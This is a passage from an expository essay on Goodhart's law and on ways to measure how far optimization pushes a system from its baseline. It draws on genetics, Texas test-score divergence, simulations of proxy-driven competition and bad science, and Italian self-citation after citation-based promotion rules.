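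A proxy can withstand far more selection when its errors are normally distributed. By an approximate formula for that case, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative among the selected candidates up to about 36 bits, or one candidate chosen from 50 billion. Even for thick-tailed errors, the rule is only a rough guide. In one example it gives a limit of 8 bits, but the harm began at around 22. Nobody can therefore tell from a measurement in bits alone whether a metric is close to failing. They would also need to know the tails of the error distribution, which are hard to estimate because ordinary records contain few extreme errors.

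El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation system. After each item, a user says whether the next should be higher or lower on some scale, but the user's stated preference gradually drifts towards what the system has already shown. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the target had a correlation of 0.8. Choosing the version with the highest proxy score, which amounts to 16.6 bits of selection, gave a target score of 986, while the best available version scored 56,539. They consider this suggestive but not compelling evidence about real platforms.

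Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and target are independent. They model optimization as conditioning on a proxy score above some threshold m, and let m rise. When target and error are both normal, and the target varies more than the error, the average target among the survivors approaches

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 4 and b = 1, the target reaches 80 per cent of the threshold if the two are independent. It reaches 71 per cent if c is 1, because high targets then come with high errors, and the full 100 per cent if c is −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign: the target keeps growing even though its correlation with the proxy among the survivors goes to zero.

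In the other case, the error has a thick tail and tends to be larger when the target is low. As the threshold rises, the average target falls towards its minimum, and, unexpectedly, it falls faster when the tail is thinner. At a threshold 100 times the smallest possible error, the average target is roughly one ten-thousandth of its usual value for a tail with shape parameter 3, and one hundred-millionth for the thinner tail with parameter 5. Predicting what happens to the target therefore requires knowing how it is related to the error, as well as how thick the tail is.

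Selection of this kind occurs when a ministry closes its lowest-scoring schools or a university hires the applicants with the most citations. Coaching fits this model poorly, because it produces scores that the original candidates would not have had. Measuring the fraction against current candidates can also mislead. A university that admits the top 1 per cent of applicants every year records 6.6 bits every year, even if all the applicants have since started to train for its entrance test.

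### An impossibility result

A follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), lists what a good measure of optimization would have to do. It compares a default distribution with the distribution after some action, and describes preferences by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the preferences unchanged. The requirements are:

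- Small changes in the distributions or utilities change the measure only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
- Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
- The measure is zero if average utility has not changed.
- A higher average utility always gives a higher reading.
- The reading for a mixture of two actions is the matching average of their separate readings.
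- The measure is "interesting and not weird".

The last item is informal. It rules out any measure that someone could reduce to zero by adding a terrible outcome that never happens. It also requires the measure to give new insight, as Shannon's measure of information did for probability.

The post proves that a measure meets the first six requirements only if it amounts to average utility, with zero set at the default distribution and some choice of unit. A ministry would learn nothing from such a measure that it couldn't learn from average utility, so the measure fails the seventh requirement. The proof does not rule out that an unusual choice of unit could make the measure interesting, and the post treats the result as moderately strong evidence, not proof, that no measure can meet all seven.

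The theorem implies that if schools care only about the average test score, any measure that satisfies the six formal requirements is just the rise in that average, expressed in some unit.

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, in bits, meets only three of the six formal requirements. It is unaffected by changes of scale or added constants, and it averages correctly over mixtures. It fails the other three, partly because an untouched system scores above zero.

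The post's own proposal, which comes from the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant, drops the requirement about mixtures. The measure is the smallest KL distance from the default distribution needed to reach an average utility at least as high as the one achieved. Movement beyond that minimum doesn't count. For a fall in utility, the post suggests using the smallest KL distance needed to get back to the starting point.

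The measures can give very different values for the same change. Suppose a pupil is initially equally likely to get 0, 1 or 2 marks, and a new programme then makes every pupil get 1. The KL distance is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.58 bits, since two of the three outcomes are at least as good as 1 mark. Garrabrant's gives zero, because the average was already 1.

For a proxy, Garrabrant's version has a clear advantage over plain KL because it ignores changes that do not affect the score, such as a switch from American to British spelling. It still needs a default distribution, and it depends on the route at least as much as the proxy score does.

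A commenter questioned whether a measure of optimization should depend on how desirable the outcome is. For someone who wants income, a menial job may pay more than an armed robbery, but it hardly takes more optimization. The reply was that one may want to count only useful optimization. The post also doesn't address how to add up a series of optimization events, which would be necessary for measuring a school system that goes through repeated reforms.

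### Selection and neutral drift in genetics

Population genetics comes closest to a working measure of displacement for a whole population. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) calculate the KL distance between a population under natural selection and the same population under neutrality. The neutral population still reproduces and mutates, and its gene frequencies still drift by chance. It differs only in that no genetic variant leaves more offspring on average than another.

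This baseline changes over time, because a population changes every generation even without selection. The KL distance measures only the additional change, which we can attribute to selection because selection is the only thing that differs between the two distributions.

Hledík and colleagues measure the distance at three levels:

- The population state is the list of how common each genotype (each complete genetic sequence) is.
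- The genotype is the sequence of one individual drawn at random.
- The phenotype is an observable trait of that individual, such as how strongly it expresses a gene.

The distance can only stay the same or shrink from each level to the next, because each description leaves out some information from the previous one. Selection can make populations more or less varied without changing the average frequency of any genotype. This change shows up in the population state but not in a randomly drawn individual. Two different genotypes can also produce the same trait, so a change from one to the other doesn't show up in the phenotype.

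One simulation had 40 individuals, each with 1,000 genome positions that could hold either a beneficial variant or an alternative. The trait was the number of beneficial variants, which would average 500 without selection. Under weak selection it settled well above that, at a KL distance of 88 bits from neutrality. Each position had moved by only about 0.088 bits, which corresponds to the beneficial variant being present about 67 per cent of the time rather than 50. Together, these small shifts moved the trait to values that chance would practically never produce.

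The full population state had too many possible values for them to estimate its distribution, even in a simulation, so they used the trait's 88 bits as a lower bound. The bound was close to the genotype's distance because selection acted only on that trait.

Something similar happens with exam results. Suppose an exam has four grade bands that are equally likely at the baseline, and the top two count as a pass. Two reforms each raise the pass rate from 50 to 70 per cent.

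| | Lowest band | Just below pass | Just above pass | Highest band | KL from bands (bits) | KL from pass or fail (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Better teaching for all | 15% | 15% | 35% | 35% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Coaching near the pass mark | 25% | 5% | 45% | 25% | 0.27 | 0.12 |

If a ministry records only passes, the two reforms look identical. If it records bands, coaching shows more than twice as much displacement as the other reform, and individual marks or full answer scripts could show still more. Someone has to choose how much detail to record, and no level is the correct one, because coarse records miss much of what schools do and fine records include many changes unrelated to the test.

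The total distance also depends on whether the pupils' results are independent. In the simulation, Hledík and colleagues could multiply the distance at one position by 1,000 because the positions were nearly independent. If the results of 100,000 pupils were independent, 0.12 bits each would add up to 12,000 bits. But pupils share teachers and schools copy each other's timetables, so adding up the distances for individual pupils does not give the distance for the whole system. Estimating that distance directly would require many reruns of the same country's history.

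### A neutral economy

Economists could try to construct a baseline like the genetic one for an economy whose firms all pursue profit. In that baseline, firms would still open, close and imitate one another, but their chances of growth and survival would not depend on profit. Economists could simulate such an economy, but nobody could observe it.

Even in the simulation, the analogy is imperfect because new variants arise differently. Mutations occur without regard to whether they will be useful, so removing differences in reproduction removes the optimization. But a firm usually creates a new product because somebody expects it to make money, and a head teacher changes the timetable because it might raise scores. If profit did not affect which firms survived, the economy would still be full of people trying to make a profit. To get a neutral baseline, the modeller would also have to remove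 those people's plans and invent what they did instead.

The baseline is easier to define for a narrower metric, such as school test results. In a neutral school system, parents, inspectors and head teachers would not know the results, but everything else would be the same. A ministry could approximate this by withholding results in some randomly chosen districts. Without such an experiment, it has to substitute another baseline, usually an earlier year or another place, though neither is likely to be free of pressure.

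Geneticists can sometimes estimate the baseline by experiment. Biologists have inserted random DNA sequences into yeast and bacteria and measured how strongly each one drives a gene. Hledík and colleagues point out that this approximates the neutral distribution for that trait. Researchers have no equivalent collection of random schools, and most random arrangements of staff and pupils would not be schools.

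### KL distance in speeches and books

Historians and linguists have measured KL distances in large collections of text by using other texts as the baseline. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, analysed more than 40,000 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament. A statistical model reduced each speech to a mixture of topics, based on which words tend to occur together. They then calculated two distances for every speech:

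- Novelty is the speech's KL distance from the speeches before it.
- Transience is its KL distance from the speeches after it.

Barron and colleagues define resonance as novelty minus transience. A speech with high resonance differed from the speeches before it and resembled those after it. In a system at equilibrium, running the debates backwards would make no statistical difference, so new speeches would on average be as different from later speeches as from earlier ones. Instead, more novel speeches had higher resonance. They conclude that the parliament favoured new patterns of speech, though the effect faded after about a day of debate.

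This is good evidence that the debates moved in a direction rather than just fluctuating. The reasons for the movement are less clear. Committee speeches that introduced new business were the most novel category, at 1.31 standard deviations above average, and they marked a change of subject. The deputy Théodore Vernier, an expert on taxation, gave novel speeches with little resonance. Barron and colleagues suggest that speakers like Vernier either lacked influence or settled questions so conclusively that the assembly moved on to other subjects, and the distances are the same in either case.

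The speeches of Robespierre, on the left, were more novel than average and had high resonance. The conservative Abbé Maury's speeches were 0.46 standard deviations less novel than average but still had more resonance than their novelty predicted, because Maury kept the conversation on its existing track. A deputy can therefore be influential while producing very little displacement, so an axis based on displacement would miss successful efforts to prevent change.

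Other researchers have applied KL to longer periods. *Linguistic Variation and Change in 250 Years of English Scientific Writing* compares decades and splits the total distance into contributions from individual words and grammatical patterns. *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion* treats a rise in KL over time as a sign that the agenda has become less stable. Both can identify what changed and when, but neither includes a distribution for what people would have written or worried about without a particular pressure.

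*Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* compares word frequencies between pairs of years, and its subtitle refers to "strong limits" on what such data can reveal about cultural change. One problem is that word frequencies can shift even if no author writes differently, for example if libraries scan more scientific books from later decades. School results can similarly shift when a different mix of pupils sits the test.

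In the Google Books study, the KL distance would be infinite if a word appeared in one year and had zero probability in the comparison year. Any society-wide KL measure would face the same problem, because societies regularly produce things that were absent from the baseline, such as a new kind of tutoring software. The study therefore uses a symmetric measure with an upper limit. A common one is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and cannot exceed 1 bit. Once the two distributions have no outcomes in common, the divergence stays at 1 bit even if the society moves further from its baseline.

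### The proxy's own rise

The rise in the proxy itself is the easiest displacement to measure, and Gao and colleagues tried it as a plot axis in their experiments. A ministry already has the average score for every year and needs no model of all possible outcomes. Dividing the rise by the standard deviation of pupils' scores gives an effect size, which puts tests with different marking scales in a common unit. If scores are normally distributed and only their average changes, a rise of δ standard deviations equals a KL distance of δ²/2 nats per pupil.

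Texas in the 1990s is a good test case because pupils there took two kinds of test. The Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) was the state's own high-stakes test. Pupils had to pass it to finish high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tested samples of pupils across the country and carried no rewards or penalties. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compared the gains on the two tests.

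Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP, the rise was 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. For white pupils the figures allow a rough breakdown:

| White fourth-graders, reading, 1994–98 | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| State test | 0.31 |
| NAEP, Texas | 0.13 |
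| NAEP, whole country | 0.05 |

If the national trend is used as the baseline, 0.05 of the state-test gain would have happened anyway. Another 0.08 was specific to Texas and also appeared on NAEP. The remaining 0.18, more than half of the total, appeared only on the test with stakes. This breakdown depends on assuming that NAEP captures the target, that a standard deviation means the same on both tests, and that the rest of the country was under no pressure to raise scores, although several other states introduced rewards and penalties for test results in the same decade.

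Pupils of colour gained up to 0.18 standard deviations more than white pupils on the state test, but only 0.02 more on NAEP. The gap between white and black pupils' average scores shrank substantially on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP. A ceiling on the state test may explain part of this discrepancy, since pupils already near full marks had little room to improve.

Some of Texas's improvement was real. Its NAEP scores for fourth-grade mathematics rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than in the country as a whole, though state-test gains over an overlapping period were larger still. An earlier RAND study had singled out Texas, North Carolina and Michigan for above-average NAEP gains, as Viadero (2000) reported. Texas could do better than other states on NAEP and still have state-test gains several times larger than NAEP supported,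 so the two studies are easier to reconcile than Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* suggests. That article presents them as seemingly contradictory and notes that the second appeared two weeks before a presidential election.

Klein and colleagues did not establish why the two tests diverged. They considered narrow test preparation plausible, because the state published its questions after each round and the next year's looked much the same. Practising those question types raises the score, but so does learning to read better, and holding weaker pupils back a year can raise a grade's average. Since all three can raise the proxy, a rise of 0.31 on the horizontal axis could come with a large gap or with none.

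Plotting the gap against the proxy's rise can also mislead, because the gap is calculated from the proxy. If one year's test is easier and adds 0.1 standard deviations to every score, the point moves 0.1 to the right and 0.1 up. A series of easier and harder tests would then produce a rising line even if teaching and test preparation never changed. Plotting the NAEP gain against the state-test gain avoids this, because an easy state test affects only the state-test gain.

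NAEP could show the divergence statewide but not for a particular school, because it did not report school results or run every year. Klein and colleagues had some school-level evidence from about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, who took three other tests a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of the three generally did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But the correlations between schools' average scores on the state test and their averages on the other tests ranged from −0.07 to 0.21. Individual pupils' scores on the state test correlated moderately with their scores on the others, at around 0.5. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from 20 schools in one part of the state, but thought the result was a good reason to check high-stakes scores regularly against an outside test.

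## Selection strength

Selection strength is how strongly reward, survival or imitation depends on the proxy. It quantifies, for example, the difference between the Texas state test, which carried high stakes, and NAEP, which carried none. Because selection strength measures effort, a ministry can often calculate it from its own rules before any scores change.

Selection on a metric takes two forms, incentives and selection proper. Incentives work through people's choices, as when a head teacher expects a bonus for higher scores and changes the timetable. Selection proper works through which people or organizations survive and get copied, as when a ministry closes low-scoring schools and new schools imitate high-scoring ones. It can shift a whole system even if no head teacher thinks about the score.

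### Incentives and the slope of pay

The simplest incentive is a linear contract:

pay = fixed wage + b × proxy.

The slope b is the strength of the incentive. If a head teacher earns £100 for each extra point on the school's average, b is £100 per point, and under a flat wage it is zero.

Economists use "multitasking" models to work out the best slope when a worker can raise the proxy in more than one way. Suppose a teacher can put effort t into teaching and effort k into drilling exam technique. A unit of either raises the score by one point, but only teaching raises learning, by one point per unit. The effort costs the teacher (t² + k²)/2, in the same units as pay. If the slope is b, meaning that pay rises by b for each point of score, the teacher does best by setting t and k equal to b. The score then rises by 2b and learning by b, which leaves a gap of b.

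In this example the gap is proportional to the slope, so b would work well as the horizontal axis. If a point of learning is worth one unit, the value of the learning minus the cost of the effort is b − b², which is highest when b is 0.5. If drilling had no effect on scores, the best slope would be 1. The worse the measure, the weaker the best incentive, which Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, describes as the central result of the multitasking literature. With a useless measure, an employer may do best to pay a flat wage.

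The slope is harder to use outside the model. A bonus of £100 per point is a stronger incentive for a poorly paid teacher than for a rich one, and there is no standard way to convert pounds per test point into promotions per citation. Many incentives also depend on thresholds. A school that earns a bonus when 60 per cent of its pupils pass gains nothing by moving from 40 to 50 per cent but gets the full bonus by moving from 59 to 60, so no single slope describes the incentive.

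### The selection differential and the cost of selection

Breeders measure selection itself with the selection differential. They take the average of a trait among the parents of the next generation, counting each parent once per offspring, and subtract the average for the whole population. For schools, the "parents" are the schools that other schools imitate.

Suppose half of all schools coach intensively and average 70 points, while the rest average 60, so the overall average is 65. The relative fitness of each type is how often other schools copy a school of that type, divided by the average for all schools. If coaching schools have a relative fitness of 1.2 and the others 0.8, the copied schools average 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66 points. The selection differential is the difference between 66 and 65, or 1 point.

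Hledík and colleagues, whose genetic model supplied a population-wide KL distance, use another measure, the cost of selection:

C = Σ (frequency of type) × (relative fitness) × log₂(relative fitness).

In the example, this is 0.5 × 1.2 × log₂ 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × log₂ 0.8, or 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits. It equals the KL divergence between choosing a school to copy with selection and choosing one at random.

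| Relative fitness of coaching schools | Relative fitness of other schools | Selection differential (points) | Cost of selection (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.029 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.19 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The selection differential grows in proportion to the coaching schools' advantage. The KL distance grows roughly with the square of that advantage while the advantage is small. Dividing the differential by the standard deviation of schools' scores, here 5 points, gives an effect size.

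The cost includes every difference in how often others copy a school, whatever the reason. If head teachers imitated schools with attractive buildings, the cost could be high while the selection differential for test scores was zero. The differential is therefore better for measuring dependence on one proxy, although it can also be nonzero by accident if schools with attractive buildings happen to have high scores.

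Hledík and colleagues note that the strength of selection also has practical limits, because the number of offspring can vary only between zero and the most an organism can produce. Similarly, a successful laboratory can train only so many students who go on to found their own laboratories.

### Why cost and displacement are not proportional

Hledík and colleagues proved that the cost of selection limits how fast displacement can grow. In a population of N individuals that reproduce asexually, the population's KL distance from neutrality can rise in one generation by at most N times the average cost. The actual rise is often far smaller, and how much smaller depends on the strength of selection.

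Suppose a country has 100 schools, each of which picks a school to copy every year, and only one of them drills pupils on past papers. If the schools choose at random, one school's practice will eventually spread to all of them by luck, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that it will be drilling. If the ministry instead orders every school to copy the one that drills, drilling takes over within a year.

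The order raises the probability of that final outcome from 1 to 100 per cent, a displacement of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The drilling school has a frequency of 0.01 and a relative fitness of 100, so the cost is 0.01 × 100 × log₂ 100, which is also 6.6 bits. The strongest possible selection therefore produces one bit of displacement per unit of cost.

With random copying, all 100 schools would pick the drilling school in the same year with a probability of 1 in 100¹⁰⁰, which corresponds to 664 bits. Of these, 6.6 bits concern which practice won, about a hundredth of what the bound would have allowed. The other 657 concern how quickly it won, which makes no difference to where the schools ended up.

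Weak selection changes the path much less. If head teachers only slightly prefer the drilling school, its practice spreads and retreats much as it would by chance, but is a little more likely to take over in the end. Hledík and colleagues found that such weak selection can yield up to N bits per unit of cost, where N is the number of schools, so the limit for 100 schools is 100 bits per unit. But raising the chance of a takeover from 1 to 2 per cent is a displacement of only 0.006 bits, although the cost could in principle be as low as a hundredth of that.

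Weak selection produces large displacements when it acts on many things at once. In the simulation with 1,000 genome positions, selection amounting to only 0.0012 bits per generation kept the population 88 bits from neutrality. That is about 71,000 bits maintained for each bit per generation of selection. At the same mutation rate, the researchers' formula for very strong selection on a single position allows only about 1,400.

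This simulation also shows that selection can continue without further displacement. Mutations keep undoing the effects of selection, so the cost of selection recurs every generation. Similarly, in a school system, teachers who know the test retire and new ones have to learn it. If a ministry added up the cost of selection year by year, the total would rise indefinitely even with no further change in the schools.

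The same total cost moves a system much further when it consists of many slight preferences than when it consists of one drastic order, so an axis based on cost depends on the route taken, even for a single population and trait. Very strong selection can also slow later change by removing variety. Hledík and colleagues mention that breeders who select too hard get a faster immediate response but a smaller one in the long run.

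### A model with both incentives and selection

Braganza's simulation combines the two forms of selection strength, and its competitors also care about the target. It has 100 agents, who could be scientists, schools or firms. Each has a practice, represented by an angle θ, and chooses an amount of effort e. The target lies at an angle γ from the proxy, and each agent's results are

proxy = e × cos θ

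target = e × cos(γ − θ).

In most runs γ is 45 degrees, as it would be in the teacher example, where drilling and teaching raise the score equally but only teaching raises learning. An agent who puts in 10 units of effort with a fully proxy-oriented practice (θ = 0) scores 10 on the proxy and contributes 7.1 to the target. With a fully target-oriented practice (θ = 45 degrees), the same effort scores 7.1 on the proxy and contributes 10 to the target. When γ exceeds 90 degrees, fully proxy-oriented work harms the target.

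Two parameters control selection strength. Competition, c, is the fraction of agents who count as losers, so at c = 0.9 only the top tenth on the proxy are winners. Selection pressure, p, is the probability that a loser drops out in a given round. Each round then has two phases:

- In the decision phase, the agents take turns to adjust their effort. They weigh its cost against the satisfaction of contributing to the target, multiplied by an intrinsic motivation g, and against their position relative to the threshold between winners and losers. Falling short of the threshold counts 2.25 times as much as exceeding it by the same amount.
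- In the evolution phase, some losers drop out. For each one, a randomly chosen winner gains an offspring, who inherits the winner's practice with a small random change, typically about 2 degrees. Offspring do not inherit talent.

When p is 0.1, about 1 in 100 agents drops out per round if c is 0.1, and about 9 in 100 if c is 0.9. Raising c therefore strengthens selection and also changes the incentive, while raising p only speeds up replacement.

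Over the first 100 rounds, selection strength appears to matter a great deal. Practices start at an average of 22.5 degrees, halfway between proxy and target, and move towards the proxy faster when competition is more intense. A plot of practices against c at this point would show a clear slope.

Braganza then ran the model for 10,000 rounds with a moderate intrinsic motivation, and this slope disappeared. Practices stopped moving before they became fully proxy-oriented, at a similar angle for every level of competition. Agents whose practices drifted further towards the proxy needed less effort to reach a given score, but their work gave them less satisfaction. On average, they no longer made enough effort to stay among the winners.

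Braganza varied the parameters one at a time to see which affected the final angle:

| Parameter | Values tested | Effect on final proxy orientation | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and target, γ | 0–180° | Large; rises, then falls | Not a main factor |
| Intrinsic motivation, g | 0–10 | Large; more motivation means less proxy orientation | Not a main factor |
| Competition, c | 0.1–0.9 | Little or none | Faster |
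| Selection pressure, p | 0.001–1 | Little or none | Faster |

More than 100 further runs with other starting values gave the same grouping. In this model, then, the strength of selection mainly determines how soon practices become corrupt, and c and p can partly stand in for time. How corrupt they become depends on the quality of the proxy and on how much people care about the target.

The gap can still depend on c in the long run, because it depends on effort as well as practice. At an angle of 10 degrees, for example, the proxy exceeds the target by 0.17 per unit of effort, so the gap is 1.7 if agents make 10 units of effort and 0.8 if they make 5.

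In the 100-round runs without intrinsic motivation, average effort first rose with competition as agents worked harder to clear the threshold, then fell at high levels of competition because agents gave up when the threshold was far out of reach. Average results on both proxy and target peaked at a c of about 0.6. In the 10,000-round runs, the best c was about 0.2. Agents with target-oriented practices were especially likely to give up under intense competition, even if they were talented, so some of the early movement away from the target happened without any agent changing its practice.

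The fall in effort depends on a psychological assumption. In Braganza's standard model, each further step below the threshold hurts less than the one before, so agents who are far behind gain little by catching up partway. When Braganza made satisfaction proportional to distance from the threshold and let winners reproduce in proportion to their scores, the peak disappeared, but the limit on corruption remained. In another version, where agents could choose their practice as well as their effort, they settled about twice as far from the pure proxy direction as before, and c and p mattered less even for speed.

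These results come from a simulation whose parameters nobody has measured in the real world, such as the angle between citation counts and good research. The results still show two ways selection strength can fail as an axis. At high levels of competition, c can rise while effort falls, and a plot against c can look steep or flat depending on how long the system has been running.

### Selection without any intention to game

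Selection can corrupt a proxy even when nobody responds to the incentive. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modelled 100 laboratories whose researchers never cheat or adjust their methods to get ahead. The laboratories differ in how much care they take, and those that publish more are more likely to pass their methods on to new laboratories.

The care a laboratory takes, e, runs from 1 to 100. More care means fewer projects and fewer false positives (results that support a false hypothesis). The probability of starting a project in a given round is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e, and the false-positive rate is

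α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e),

where W is the probability of detecting a true effect. One in ten hypotheses is true, and laboratories can publish a new result only if it is positive. With W fixed at 0.8, the formulas give the following for a laboratory at the starting level of care and one at the lowest:

| | Care of 75 | Care of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of starting a project per round | 0.63 | 1.00 |
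| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| New papers per round | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

A careless laboratory in the simulation publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one. In each round, the simulation draws ten laboratories at random, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods with occasional small changes. This is best-of-n selection with n = 10, applied to laboratories instead of answers. Over a million rounds, average care fell towards the minimum and false findings came to dominate the literature.

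Replication, in which laboratories repeat earlier studies, did not prevent the decline in care. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, a laboratory lost 100 times as much credit when one of its findings failed to replicate as it gained for a new finding, and in some runs half of all studies were replications. Care declined more slowly but still fell nearly to its minimum, because some careless laboratories avoided detection and the most successful of them left the most descendants.

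Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its published description and found a programming error. In the runs where laboratories' inclination to replicate could evolve, the original program used the starting value throughout instead of each laboratory's own. In the corrected version, replication grew to make up nearly all research after about 730,000 rounds, then declined. Care still collapsed, and the false-positive rate still rose to 0.67. Smaldino and McElreath (2023), in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*, acknowledged the error and kept their conclusions.

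In this model, the slope of pay would not measure pressure, because the researchers do not respond to rewards. The pressure comes entirely from which laboratories have successors. The model also has no equivalent of Braganza's intrinsic motivation, which may be why care keeps falling until it reaches the minimum. Smaldino and McElreath drew ten laboratories in every run, so their results do not show how the outcome would vary with the strength of selection.

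Their evidence from real science is weaker than their model. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power (the probability that a study detects an effect that exists) in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was only 0.24 and had not improved, despite decades of appeals from statisticians. This fits their argument, but habit or tight budgets could also explain the lack of improvement. They call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

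### Measuring selection in hiring and in markets

Calculating a selection differential requires the averages for both recruits and applicants, but hiring figures often cover only the recruits. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, in which new recruits had 12.5 publications on average in 2005 and 22 in 2013. This rise could reflect stronger selection on publication counts, more publications among applicants, or both. If the applicants' average rose from 8 to 17.5 over the same period, the differential was 4.5 publications in both years, and the committees' preference for prolific candidates had not changed.

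To measure how strongly firms' growth depends on productivity, an economist can compare each firm's growth with its productivity relative to the rest of its industry. There are at least three ways to report the result. Suppose a firm that is 10 per cent more productive than average tends to grow 1 percentage point faster per year. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 20 per cent for productivity and 10 percentage points for growth.

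- The slope is 0.1 percentage points of growth per 1 per cent of productivity.
- The share of the variation in growth that productivity accounts for is only 4 per cent, since it contributes a standard deviation of 2 points out of 10.
- The selection differential is 0.4 per cent, which is how much the shift of business towards more productive firms raises average productivity in a year.

If growth became less erratic for unrelated reasons, the share would rise while the other two figures stayed the same. The share is therefore a poor measure of pressure by itself, although it shows how much of firms' success has other causes. A low slope could mean that markets select weakly, or that they select strongly on something other than productivity, such as profit from market power.

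The strength of market selection also affects how much harm a bad metric can do inside a firm. Braganza notes that economists often assume firms with harmful bonus schemes lose out to competitors, which would limit the damage. It is unclear what would limit it for a whole society. A country has only one national school system, so no rival will replace it if its test is poor.

### Citation counts and promotion in Italy

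Italy made a sharp change in selection strength that researchers could study. Under a 2010 law, anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor needs a national qualification. In the natural sciences, medicine and engineering, the rules published in June 2012 required candidates to pass thresholds on at least two of three indicators:

- the number of journal articles;
- the number of citations;
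- the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h publications with at least h citations each.

The threshold was initially the median for professors already at that rank, so a candidate for full professor generally had to beat half of the existing full professors on two indicators. A committee then made the final decision. Self-citations counted in full. Officials recalculate the thresholds for each round, so if everyone inflates their citations, the thresholds rise, much as in Braganza's model.

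Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for a country-wide response to such evaluation by comparing Italy with ten other large producers of research. Their measure, "inwardness", is the percentage of a country's citations that come from the country itself. It includes self-citations and citations from "citation clubs", whose members cite each other to raise their counts.

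| Rise in inwardness (percentage points) | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Average of the other ten countries | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Italy's increase was 6.5 points larger in the second period than in the first, compared with 2.4 points for the other countries, which leaves about 4 points particular to Italy. In 23 of 27 fields, Italy had the largest second-period increase of the group.

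Inwardness can rise for reasons other than strategic citation. More collaboration with other countries can raise it, for example, because the measure counts citations from any co-author's country, but Baccini and colleagues found no unusual growth in Italian collaboration. Italian researchers might also have moved into narrower specialities. Baccini and colleagues had no direct evidence against this, but thought it implausible that it would happen suddenly in most fields and only in Italy. They concluded that strategic citation was the most likely explanation. The acceleration began around 2010, slightly before the rules took effect. They attributed this to new papers citing older ones, so that a change in citation habits also raises the figures for earlier years.

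Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) disputed the method in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*. They objected that inwardness can rise when self-citations fall, if other citations fall faster, and that the comparison did not control statistically for other influences. The measure also covers the humanities, where the promotion rules did not use citations, and researchers outside universities, who had little interest in the qualification.

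Abramo and colleagues, who criticised the country-level study, found a modest change in the same direction in their own study. They followed 15,037 Italian professors and counted a self-citation only when the same person had written both papers. Self-citations per paper rose about 15 per cent, from 1.74 in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017. After adjusting for factors such as the number of citable papers, co-authors and degree of specialisation, they estimated an increase of 9.5 per cent. The increase appeared in every discipline and at every academic rank, with few extreme cases.

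They also came closest to measuring a response to different amounts of pressure. They expected a smaller increase among full professors, who had already reached the top rank, and among associate professors who had already qualified for promotion. The increase did vary with the strength of the incentive. This is better evidence for an effect of the rules than the national trend is, because there is no obvious reason a worldwide change in citation habits would follow Italian promotion prospects. However, the sample included only people who held posts throughout 2001–2017, so it left out younger scientists seeking their first post, who may have felt the most pressure.

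Abramo and colleagues caution that more self-citation need not mean gaming. Professors who know that citations count may take more care to credit their own earlier work. This matters for judging the professors but less for judging the metric, since in either case citation counts rise without any improvement in the research. Self-citations can also lead to more citations from other people. Abramo and colleagues quote an estimate that each self-citation adds about one of these after a year and about three after five years.

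D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) gave a more sceptical reply in *The false myth of the rise in self-citations*. Using a database of the world's 100,000 most-cited scientists, they concluded that self-citation was not a significant problem among Italy's scientific elite. But scientists cited that often had little need for more citations to pass a threshold set at the median, so the result is compatible with a rise in self-citation among colleagues closer to the threshold.

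Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, corrected a flaw in the earlier country-level study. That study counted all citations up to 2016, so recent papers had less time to collect them. Because self-citations tend to arrive sooner than citations from others, this made inwardness appear to rise everywhere. With a fixed two-year window, country self-citation fell in most of the 50 countries they studied, but Italy still diverged from the rest of the G10 from 2010 onwards.

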